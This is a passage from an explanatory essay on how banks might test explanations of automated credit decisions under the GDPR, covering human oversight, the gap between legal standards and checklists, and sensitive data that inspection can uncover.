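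Human oversight requires a test of the reviewers' decisions rather than the quality of the chart, because an explanation can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The bank would have to run this test with its own staff and cases.

### Does this turn a legal standard into a checklist?

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, from standards, such as a duty to drive carefully. A driver can obey the speed limit by watching the speedometer, but driving carefully requires judging the road, the weather and the traffic. State and colleagues note that the GDPR and its official guidelines leave the rights to contest a decision and obtain an explanation as standards, without specific procedures for controllers to follow. A table of tools and tests could encourage a bank to treat these standards as rules.

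A bank could pass the test for individual notice with a letter that gives "tradeline 4471, status 8" as the reason. The reason would be accurate, and rerunning the policy without that entry would change the result, but hardly any customer would recognise it as a loan in default. Cookie banners were meant to give people control over their data, but many nudge them into agreeing, and State and colleagues fear that a single format for every explanation could have a similar result.

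Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues go further and hold that the legal qualities of an explanation cannot be measured numerically and must be judged in each situation. Sovrano's team drew on their work but still produced a score, and described its table of legal requirements as a possible "compliance checklist". Averaging across qualities makes the problem worse, because under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment brevity does not make a false reason more acceptable.

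Developers still have to choose their tools long before a court considers a complaint. Without agreed tests, a bank may pick whichever method is cheapest or most flattering, and an engineer cannot build software to a requirement whose only criterion is "meaningful". The tests are more informative when a system fails than when it passes. If the reviewer removes the January default and the system still cuts the limit, the statement "without the default, we would have kept your limit" is false, however a court defines "meaningful". If the limit stays at €4,000, the statement is true, but somebody still has to judge whether the customer can understand it and whether the default was a lawful reason.

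The objection therefore rules out a total score and any claim that passing the tests amounts to compliance. It is much weaker against using the tests to reject bad explanations. Even then, a busy compliance department may stop reading at the fourth column of the table and leave no one responsible for the gaps in the fifth. To prevent this, the bank could assign each gap to a named person. For example, it could require one of its lawyers to confirm in writing which contract term permits a cut based on a default.

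Inspection results also cannot be matched to duties just once, because an inspection can change which duties apply. Suppose the reviewer discovers that the forecast of default losses depends heavily on how much a customer spends at pharmacies. The bank had treated this as ordinary purchasing data, but it may reveal that she is ill. If so, it is sensitive data under the GDPR, and the bank can use it in automated decisions only with her explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A letter naming pharmacy spending as the main reason would be accurate, but she would also learn from it that the bank may have had no right to use the information.
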